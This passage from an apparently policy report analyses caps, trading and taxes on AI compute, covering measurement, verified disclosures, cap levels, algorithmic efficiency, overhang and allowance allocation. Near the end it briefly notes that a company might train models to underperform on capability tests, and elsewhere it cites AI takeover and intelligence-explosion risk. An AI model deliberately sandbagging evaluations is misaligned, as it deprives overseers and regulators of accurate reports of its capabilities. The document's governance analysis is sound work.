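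6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

which is close to the hardware figure for 8-bit precision and 35 per cent utilisation. A large gap between the two would suggest that some input was wrong or that the chips had also done other work. The second method is harder to apply to models with more complex designs, such as those that use only some of their parameters for each token.

Public estimates are too rough to serve as baselines for individual companies. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 at 384,000 H100-equivalents based on the company's power capacity, and at 506,000 based on its spending on cloud services. The second estimate is 32 per cent higher, and an error of about that size removed most of the real cut in the two-firm market. The two methods give much closer estimates for the end of 2025, 1.74 million and 1.64 million, but the 90 per cent range around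 the first still runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A regulator would need the companies' own records, as EU governments did in 2004, and would have the same reason to check them.

### Which computation needs an allowance

A new model begins with pre-training, in which it learns general patterns from a very large body of data. The developer may then use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to the results. Some of the data may be synthetic, meaning another AI model produced it. Before and during training, researchers run many experiments, most of which never become part of a product.

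There is no agreed standard for which computation counts as training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act also counts other computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and places extra duties on its developer.

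A narrow definition of project costs can make an expensive project look cheap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model used as a teacher for V3. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything they spend on a project, including teacher models and discarded versions. They contrast this with guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded versions.

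The table shows an invented developer that uses 100 million H100-hours a year. Its figures loosely follow Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, and that most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

| Activity | H100-hours (million) | Final pre-training only | All work on the final model | All capabilities compute |
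|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 8 | – | 8 | 8 |
| Synthetic data for the model | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Failed and exploratory experiments | 25 | – | – | 25 |
| Customer inference that feeds later training | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| Other customer inference | 45 | – | – | – |
| Work done only for safety | 5 | – | – | – |
| **Total needing allowances** | | **10** | **22** | **50** |

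Capabilities compute, in the last column, is all the compute that helps to make AI systems more capable. If a government cuts it by 30 per cent, the developer's total falls from 50 million hours to 35 million. If the government instead cuts final pre-training by 30 per cent, the run shrinks from 10 million hours to 7 million, but the developer can move the other 3 million to reinforcement learning or experiments and keep its capabilities compute at 50 million. The developer may lose little by doing so, since Erben and colleagues find that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on letting models reason for longer before they answer.

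*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives another argument against limiting only training runs. If researchers keep improving their methods while training is on hold, a company that is later allowed to train could apply those improvements all at once and make a sudden leap in capabilities. In the meantime, a rival could steal the unused methods. A cap on all capabilities compute would slow the research as well. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants leading AI companies to slow down.

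The narrower cap does have a practical attraction, because a few very large runs are easier to list than thousands of experiments. Lifland replies that auditors would have to check the rest of a company's compute anyway, to make sure no training run was taking place there.

A broad cap requires more judgement about individual activities. Customer inference is an example, because a company can train its next model on the answers its current one gives to customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies under a limit on research compute should agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. Otherwise they could obtain through their customers much of the data they would have used research compute to produce.

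Casper and colleagues would leave out models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, because the computation behind them is hard to trace and anyone can use them. They suggest an exception for anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier computation.

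Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data or testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If this work needed allowances, companies would have a reason to do less of it. But much safety research also makes models more useful, and companies would gain from describing ordinary research as safety work. They would therefore require a written justification that an auditor can check. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably distinguish safety research from other research, and prefers to make companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that described capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors.

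Christoph's permits cover training runs, while Bornstein and Bedi's allowances cover inference. The invented developer would therefore need no allowances under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for its experiments or its final pre-training run.

### A proposal for verified disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project set out how a company could measure its capabilities compute and let others check the result (Dean and Larsen, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). The system, called verified compute allocation disclosures, would not involve tradable allowances, but an allowance scheme for capabilities compute would need much the same data.

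The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip type, the number of hours and who started the job. Entries for research jobs also identify the code, the datasets and any other jobs or AI agents the job launched. Entries for inference record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used for training. The log includes transcripts unless the company has promised the customer not to keep them.

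Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains with compute classified as everything else. The company also estimates how much capacity stood idle, for example because chips were broken or new ones were not yet running.

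They illustrate the result with this split:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These figures are hypothetical. Capabilities work accounts for 66 per cent of the compute if it includes the customer inference that feeds into training.

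The company would publish such a breakdown about every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. A sample of this size would usually catch large errors. If a tenth of the compute reported outside the capabilities category really belonged in it, the chance that none of the misclassified projects would appear among 30 draws is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If the share were only 2 per cent, the chance would be about 55 per cent. Someone would also have to recognise a misclassified project from its description.

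Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see went to the uses the company claims and that the company has no unreported compute. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's AI law, SB 53, and later moving to financial reports or dedicated regulation.

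Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even then, but nobody has yet tested such a system.

The same error matters more under a tighter limit. Suppose a disclosure understates capabilities work by 6 per cent of the company's total compute. If the company reports 66 per cent, the true figure is 72 per cent, about a tenth higher. If it reports 15 per cent, the limit in Dean and Larsen's main example, the true figure is 21 per cent, two-fifths higher.

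### How a unit of compute differs from a tonne of carbon dioxide

Total compute should be fairly easy to meter. Software already assigns jobs to chips and can record when each job starts and stops. The regulator would also have few companies to deal with. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By comparison, the regulators of China's carbon market have to check the emissions of thousands of companies.

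The difficulty is deciding what the compute was for. A power station can work out its carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel it burns and the fuel's carbon content, and a verifier can check the result against the fuel bills without knowing how the electricity was used. An auditor of capabilities compute has to determine the purpose of every large job. A cap on all compute would avoid this problem, but companies could then meet it by cutting customer services or safety research instead of capabilities research.

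A unit of compute is also less closely tied to harm than a tonne of carbon dioxide. An H100-hour might be used to help train a dangerous model, to answer a question about cooking or to test a safeguard, which may reduce the risk. Harm also depends on what happens after training, including who can use the model and what protections the developer has built in.

The relationship between compute and performance also changes over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how better chips and algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, so that more developers can reach it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate continued for three years, a training run would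 achieve what had previously taken 16 times as much compute.

Capabilities also do not always grow smoothly with compute. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps appear because tests mark answers only as right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. Even if they are right, a user who needs the correct answer still experiences a jump. One more unit of compute could therefore cause almost no damage at one point and a lot at another, which makes it very hard to set a cap by comparing damage with cost.

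Existing laws use compute for a less demanding purpose than an allowance scheme would. They set thresholds to decide which models to inspect more closely, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as such a filter. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability becomes harder as algorithms improve. A threshold can work well enough as a filter even if the models above it differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

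Trading is more demanding because it treats every unit as interchangeable. If a careful developer sells a million H100-hours of allowances to a careless one, total compute stays the same but the risk may rise. Montgomery's pollution licences had a similar problem with smoke. A government could require more allowances per hour from riskier developers, but it would need to measure their risk.

If the aim is to slow AI progress in general, capabilities compute is a closer proxy, since it is one of the main inputs to that progress. The AI Futures Project still calls limits on compute an imperfect substitute for limits on risk. In principle, it would prefer to cap the risk from each company, as estimated by independent assessors. But it acknowledges that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could abuse such subjective judgements more easily than a rule based on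 counts of chips and hours.

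## How high a compute cap would be and how it would move

Once a government has chosen a unit of compute, it can limit the size of a single training run, the total that all developers use in a year, or the share of each developer's compute that goes to capabilities work. A limit on the total is enough for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, but the right kind of limit for compute depends on where the danger comes from.

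### How trading can enlarge the biggest run

Suppose five developers each receive allowances for 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so the cap is 10^27 FLOP a year. If trading is allowed, one developer can buy the other four developers' allowances and use 10^27 FLOP on a single training run. That run complies with the cap but is five times as large as any developer could carry out without trading.

The table gives amounts in units of 10^26 FLOP. The two measures of harm are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true relationship.

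| | No trading | One developer buys everything | One developer buys everything, with a limit of 2 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest run | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Harm, if proportional to the total | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm, if it rises with the square of the largest run | 4 | 100 | 4 |

If the harm is proportional to total compute, as it roughly is for a data centre's electricity use, trading lowers the cost of meeting the cap without increasing the harm. If the danger comes from the most powerful model, trading can greatly increase it, and the government also needs a limit on each training run. Banking creates the same problem without trade, because a developer that saves its allowances for five years can then train a model with five times the compute.

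A limit on each run would not be enough by itself either. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of AI companies' research and development compute, though this figure rests mainly on an estimate for one company in one year. A limit on each run would not restrict the other nine-tenths. A developer could also train a model up to the limit and then train it further in a separate run, so the limit has to count all the compute that went into a model.

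Trading fits better if the government wants to slow AI progress in general, because discoveries spread between companies and it matters less which one runs a given experiment. But the highest bidder for compute allowances may be the developer closest to a dangerous system.

### Why a share cap rises with the fleet

Dean and Larsen's proposal would limit capabilities work to 15 per cent of each company's compute. A company that doubled its number of chips could therefore double its capabilities compute without exceeding the cap.

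OpenAI's recent growth shows how much this matters. The table applies the 15 per cent cap, and the 66 per cent share that capabilities work takes up in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, to Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet, which are based on the company's power capacity.

| H100-equivalents | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 384,000 | 1,740,000 |
| 66 per cent of the fleet | 253,000 | 1,148,000 |
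| 15 per cent of the fleet | 58,000 | 261,000 |

A company with this fleet that cut its share from 66 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025 would have had slightly more capabilities compute than a year earlier. It would still have had less than a quarter of what it could otherwise have used. If a fleet grows f-fold a year, capabilities compute returns to its old level after

ln(66/15) / ln(f)

years. That is about two years if the fleet doubles annually and 16 months if it triples.

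A share cap therefore works like an emissions benchmark without a fixed total. It gives companies a reason to expand, because a company can gain one more chip for capabilities research by buying about seven and using the other six to serve customers. This makes the cap easier for industry to accept, but a government that wants to hold capabilities compute at a fixed level would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

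Percentage points would also be awkward to trade. One point of a company's fleet of 2 million H100-equivalents is 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is four points for a company with a fleet of 500,000. The regulator would have to convert each company's share into H100-hours before any sale.

### The levels proposed so far

The lowest numerical limit is in a treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.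 The ban would begin at about a thousandth of the compute that Bornstein and Bedi give for a leading model.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than too low. They also point out that capable models have already been trained with compute not far above the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would let governments change the limits later.

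Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher limit in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. He would start with a limit of 10^27 FLOP on all the compute behind a model's output and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on how fast a system may run. About 50,000 H100s would reach that speed at their full 8-bit rate. The speed limit matters because a finished model can do more, and do it faster, with more chips.

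Aguirre intends these limits mainly as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of capability and that his limits would allow some powerful and dangerous systems, which he would control through legal liability and safety licences. MIRI's draft, by contrast, is meant to stop AI capabilities from advancing much beyond their current level.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project instead proposed percentages, under which companies would have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. It recommended starting the safety minimum at about 5 per cent, so that companies would do little harm even if they misused all of that compute. When it modelled the full minimums, it assumed that the safety research would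 also advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would.

The 15 per cent cap followed in November. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Dean and Larsen say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to agree on something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

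Calero combines an absolute cap on each company's yearly research compute with a tax that rises steeply just below the cap, and adds a limit on each training run. The proposal gives no number for the research cap. A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it could manage faster progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety. A large company could try to escape the cap by splitting into smaller ones, so regulators would have to count related companies together.

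A more drastic proposal would set the limit for frontier training at zero for about ten years. The Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers who want manufacturers to switch to chips that can run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones.

| Proposal | What it limits | Level | Tradable? |
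|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Each training run | 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Aguirre | Compute behind a model, and running speed | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second | No |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Shares of each company's compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | No |
| Dean and Larsen | Capabilities share of each company's compute | 15% | No |
| Calero | Each company's research compute, and each run | Not stated | No, but includes a tax |
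| Plan A, consumer chips | Production of ordinary chips | About twice today's level | Yes |
| Plan A, economic growth | Compute | Enough for one doubling of the economy a year | Yes |

### Plan A's two uses of trading

The last two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents its central policy package, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

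Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips, but someone could in theory train a model on enough ordinary computers and phones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post from July 2026, gives the plan's estimate that a frontier model would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's current computers and phones. Nobody could gather that many unnoticed. If rapid economic growth from AI led to several times as many devices, a smaller fraction would be enough and might be easier to hide.

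Under the plan, governments would therefore act only if consumer chip production seemed on course to reach about twice its current level, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. They could then introduce cap-and-trade for these chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI. They could also do both, capping ordinary chips but not redesigned ones. In that case, manufacturers would pay for allowances only if their customers needed ordinary chips.

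Trading makes more sense for ordinary chips than for training runs, because the cap is meant to limit the world's total stock of these chips and it matters little which manufacturer makes a particular laptop. A buyer who collected millions of laptops would still be dangerous, so the plan depends on someone noticing when a buyer does this.

The other use of trading is to slow economic growth. In the scenario, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes it in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), governments use cap-and-trade for compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. They pay the proceeds as a dividend to citizens, few of whom have jobs by then. Here too the total matters more than any one user's share, though the separate rules on training would still have to prevent a buyer from using its allowances to build a superintelligence.

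Bornstein and Bedi's tradable inference allowances have a different purpose, since they aim to save energy and help smaller developers compete.

### How fast the cap must fall as algorithms improve

A tonne of carbon dioxide will do roughly as much warming in ten years' time as it does today. A FLOP will probably do more useful training. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, takes account of this. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, a government that wants to keep effective compute constant has to set

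next year's cap = this year's cap / g

so the cap falls each year by a fraction

1 − 1/g

The table starts with a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Yearly fall in the cap | Cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 67% | 4 × 10^25 |
| 3.5 | 71% | 2 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 × 10^24 |

The first row roughly matches the estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. The third row comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which compared training compute with the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do them. The relationship was similar in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The paper combined this result with a theoretical model to estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.5 a year,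 which is consistent with earlier research. But two families are a small sample, and newer methods may be improving at a different rate.

Errors in the estimated efficiency gain compound each year. If the regulator assumes a threefold annual gain and the true figure is sixfold, effective compute doubles every year and reaches eight times the intended level after three years. If the two figures are reversed, it falls to an eighth of the intended level over the same period. A carbon cap avoids this problem because its regulator never has to estimate how much more harmful a tonne has become since the previous year.

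A falling limit also becomes harder to enforce. At 8-bit precision and 35 per cent utilisation, about 560 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. After three years of 3.5-fold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, about 13 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time. If MIRI's limit fell to match, inspectors would have to find far smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by also restricting research into better algorithms. A cap on research compute would have a similar but weaker effect by leaving companies fewer chips for experiments. If it lowered the yearly gain from 3.5-fold to twofold, the limit on training runs would have to fall by 50 per cent a year instead of 71 per cent.

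A government may want to slow progress without stopping it. It can let effective compute grow h-fold a year by multiplying the physical cap by h/g each year, where g is the annual growth factor of algorithmic efficiency. If g is 3.5, letting effective compute double each year means cutting the cap by 43 per cent each year. Leaving the cap unchanged lets effective compute grow 3.5-fold a year. Even that could be a considerable slowdown, because if training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, effective compute would have grown 17.5-fold.

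Banking allowances becomes more dangerous when algorithms improve, because an allowance saved for three years would permit about 43 times as much effective compute at g = 3.5. To prevent this, the regulator could make allowances expire at the end of each year or divide every banked allowance by g annually, neither of which is necessary in a carbon market.

Regulators could instead measure what the models can do and adjust the cap accordingly. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many tests, some of them kept private to make cheating harder. A company might still train its models to do badly on the tests, so auditors would need access to internal models. Measuring capabilities avoids estimating g, but regulators could correct the cap only after capabilities have grown.

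A cap may work better if it starts loose and tightens as models improve. The AI Futures Project calculates that a cap set at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would prefer to gain that time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Tightening the cap over time would do this, but companies would have more to lose by then and would probably fight harder against it.

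### Forecasting compute without a cap

Governments can choose a limit such as 10^24 FLOP without forecasting business as usual, but they need that forecast to estimate how much the limit would cost, how long it would delay progress and what an allowance would be worth. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training compute for only some leading models, because companies publish little about it.

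Growth rates are uncertain too, and total compute and the largest training runs may grow at such different rates that a forecast of one is a poor guide to the other. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to bring new capacity into use, so growth in total compute should slow. But the largest training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies could take chips from other work. If total compute tripled each year while the largest run grew fivefold, that run's share of the total would rise from, say, 10 per cent to 28 per cent in two years.

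Suppose the largest run today takes 10^27 FLOP, and the government wants to keep runs 30 per cent below business as usual in two years. If it expects fivefold growth a year, it forecasts 2.5 × 10^28 and sets the limit at 1.75 × 10^28. But if runs would have grown only threefold a year, the largest would have reached 9 × 10^27, and the limit would be almost twice as high as anyone needed. The north-eastern American states made the same kind of mistake with their first carbon cap, but two years of rapid growth can produce a much larger error.

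### What happens when a cap ends

Chips keep improving while a cap is in force, and companies may keep adding more of them. If the cap disappears, developers can immediately use all the capacity and better methods they have accumulated. A company that raises the share of its compute used for capabilities from 15 back to 66 per cent multiplies that compute by 4.4, even if it has bought no new chips. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if an international deal collapsed, companies might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they would have had without the delay.

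How much of the delay would last is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a paused company eventually catches up with where it would have been, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, it resumes progress at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays it by two years. According to the article, the truth is somewhere in between. The first model is more plausible if progress depends on ideas and hardware that keep improving during the pause, and the second if companies have to learn from each large model before they can build the next.

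Calero would reduce the problem by raising the cap slowly instead of removing it all at once. Some progress would continue, so less unused capacity would build up. The slowdown would also have to last through the period when safety work is most useful, which Calero expects shortly before AI becomes dangerous. A six-month pause that ended too early could leave less time in that period than no pause would, because progress would be unusually fast after the pause ended.

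A long slowdown could also reduce demand for chips and so slow hardware improvement. This is less likely under a share cap, which lets companies buy as many chips as they can use to serve customers. Plan A proposes a harsher measure for international agreements, under which countries would agree to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it broke down. This would return compute to roughly its earlier level. Companies would presumably be reluctant to invest in data centres that might be destroyed for reasons outside their control.

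### Displacement to other countries

A limit in one country could let another take the lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and they conclude that a halt has to be international. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take about a year, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones and would have less to learn from during a pause.

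ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar case for limits short of a pause. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work, for example by training on the outputs of American models. It also cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give leading American companies a lead of about 13 months.

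Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a large cut costs less of the lead than one might expect. As a rough approximation, an advantage of R times gives a lead of

13 × ln(R) / ln(16)

months. If American companies reduced their capabilities compute from 66 to 15 per cent, R would fall from 16 to about 3.6 and the lead from 13 months to six. If Chinese companies still made up half of that by following, they would be three months behind. This treats the fall in compute as if it affected capabilities immediately and leaves out any growth in Chinese compute, but it fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would cost the United States part of its lead and probably not all of it.

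The reply depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American companies. Those companies are trying to stop others from training on their models, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data taken by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the United States starts with a longer lead, but slowing its own companies does less to slow Chinese ones.

A three-month lead would also leave little time to extend the cap. An agreement with China would avoid the problem, although a third country might then catch up within a few years.

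### Lost benefits

More capable AI could speed up economic growth and help find new medicines, and every year of delay would postpone these benefits. IFP would slow only the automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, and only once that research passed a threshold. Companies would then have a reason to move people and compute to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

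Supporters of a cap point out that it need not take existing models away from anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could keep using today's models and would still find new uses for them. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent as the share used for capabilities work falls to 20 per cent. This only partly answers the objection, because progress on some diseases may require a better model than any that exists.

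A cap on all compute would give up these advantages, since it would restrict a hospital's use of AI along with the training of new models. It would also conflict with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in which Fist, Khan and colleagues advise governments to target only development that could do serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of any slowdown would outweigh its downsides, partly because governments might carry it out badly. Their preferred first steps, such as more transparency and better ways to verify agreements, would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small.

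### Taxing compute instead

A government could charge for each unit of compute and let companies decide how much to use. Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities suggests a cap where a little more compute could suddenly cause great harm, and a tax where harm rises gradually. Calero follows the same logic, using caps against catastrophic accidents and misuse, and a tax against broader disruption that society needs time to adapt to.

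Like allowance trading, a tax preserves the most valuable uses of compute and eliminates the least valuable. Calero makes an exception if the companies willing to pay most are also the most dangerous. He rejects cap-and-trade mainly because a FLOP at a leading AI company is not interchangeable with one at a start-up. A uniform tax would have the same weakness, but his tax starts only above a certain amount of research compute, so small companies would pay nothing.

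In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) add practical arguments for a tax. Governments already know how to assess and collect taxes, and the revenue could pay for inspectors. The US Congress can pass a tax by simple majority through its budget procedure, while most other laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But a tax also needs a definition of what counts as AI compute, and companies could avoid it by moving their computing abroad.

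Better algorithms weaken a tax as well as a cap. Suppose an H100-hour of research costs a developer $2 and is worth $3, so a $2 tax makes it unprofitable. If better methods make that hour 3.5 times as valuable a year later, it is worth $10.50 and the developer pays the tax. Calero sees some advantage in this, because the gradual loosening relieves part of the pressure that would build up behind a fixed cap. But if the aim is to keep AI below a particular level of capability, the government would have to keep raising the tax, and would find out only afterwards whether each increase had been enough.

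## Who would receive compute allowances, and how their baseline could be redefined

A government that caps compute instead of taxing it has to decide who gets the allowances, which could be very valuable. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running them for a year would take about 15 billion H100-hours. At an allowance price of $1 per H100-hour, OpenAI's allowances would be worth about $15 billion a year.

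### Auctions, past use and equal shares

In an example with three developers, an incumbent used 80 units of compute in the base year, a rival used 20, and a start-up did not yet exist. Without a scheme they would now use 100, 80 and 20 units. The government sets a cap of 100 allowances, and each company ends up halving its use, whether it received its allowances or bought them.

| Method | Free allowances (incumbent, rival, start-up) | Allowances sold (+) or bought (−) |
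|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering from the base year | 80, 20, 0 | +30, −20, −10 |
| Division by recent use | 50, 40, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 each | −16.7, −6.7, +23.3 |
| Auction | None | −50, −40, −10 |

Grandfathering makes the two younger companies pay the oldest one. Dividing allowances by recent use amounts to updating, so it rewards companies for using more compute. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and a small company such as Harvey AI has far fewer. They fear that large companies would have to turn users away. In a working market those companies could buy more allowances, so the objection is mainly about cost. An auction treats all companies alike, although a start-up may struggle to raise the money.

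The market might not work this well with so few companies. If a start-up would pay $2 million for a block of allowances but use them to take $3 million of profit from the incumbent, the incumbent does better by refusing to sell, even if it leaves the allowances unused. It could outbid the start-up at an auction for the same reason. A government could limit how many allowances one company may hold, or reserve some for newcomers. Bornstein and Bedi mention another remedy, which is to lower the assistance factor in a company's allocation if it behaves like a monopolist.

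Grandfathering also does badly on two of the criteria that Fist and colleagues set for any policy to slow AI. They want such a policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious developers and concentrating power in a few companies. Under grandfathering, a developer that voluntarily slowed down before the base year would receive fewer allowances than one that raced ahead.

Benchmarks would suit compute used to answer customers' questions better than compute used for research. A regulator can count a company's output of answers in units such as tokens, though a token from a small model is not worth the same as one from a large model. Research has no such unit. Its output is progress in AI, and a scheme meant to slow that progress would undermine its own purpose if it gave more allowances to the companies that made the most progress.

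An auction raises money for the government, but it does not by itself spread the ownership of compute. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) make this point in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which tradable permits would go to the highest bidder. They argue that once AI can do all essential work, most income will go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots, and that a lasting reduction in inequality would then be possible only if the public shared in that income. Plan A gives the public a share through a citizen's dividend, which reaches $45,000 in 2032 according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on the forum LessWrong.

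### Choosing a base year when use doubles every six months

According to Growiec and colleagues, the computing power used to train and run frontier models doubles every six months. Emissions have never grown this fast under a trading scheme. At that rate, use grows by 41 per cent in three months. If a government plans a 30 per cent cut and then moves the base period one quarter later, the new cap is 0.7 × 1.41, or 99 per cent of the old baseline, which cancels almost all of the cut.

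Announcing a base year would also make companies rush to use more compute during it. A government might say in January that every H100-hour a company uses this year will earn it 0.7 allowances in each of the next three years. If companies expect a price of $1 per allowance and discount by 5 per cent a year, each extra hour earns allowances worth about $1.90 today. When an hour of computing costs $2, it pays to run an experiment worth only 10 cents. A chip that would otherwise stand idle costs little more than its electricity to run, so a company would gain from using it for almost anything. An inspector would find it hard to tell a pointless job from a failed experiment.

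If the aim is to slow AI, the rush to run extra computing jobs would do more harm than an equivalent rush to burn coal, because many of those jobs would be real research and would bring forward the capabilities the scheme was meant to delay.

The usual remedy is a base period that ended before anyone expected the scheme. But if use doubles every six months, a baseline from two years ago is a sixteenth of current use, and a cap 30 per cent below it would require cutting current use by about 96 per cent. A government could avoid this by using the old period only to divide the allowances and choosing the total separately.

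The old period would still affect how allowances are divided. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. A 2019 base year would therefore give most allowances to governments and universities, which could sell them to the companies. Reliable records would also be hard to find, because no law required AI companies to log their compute by purpose in those years.

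### Shares for countries

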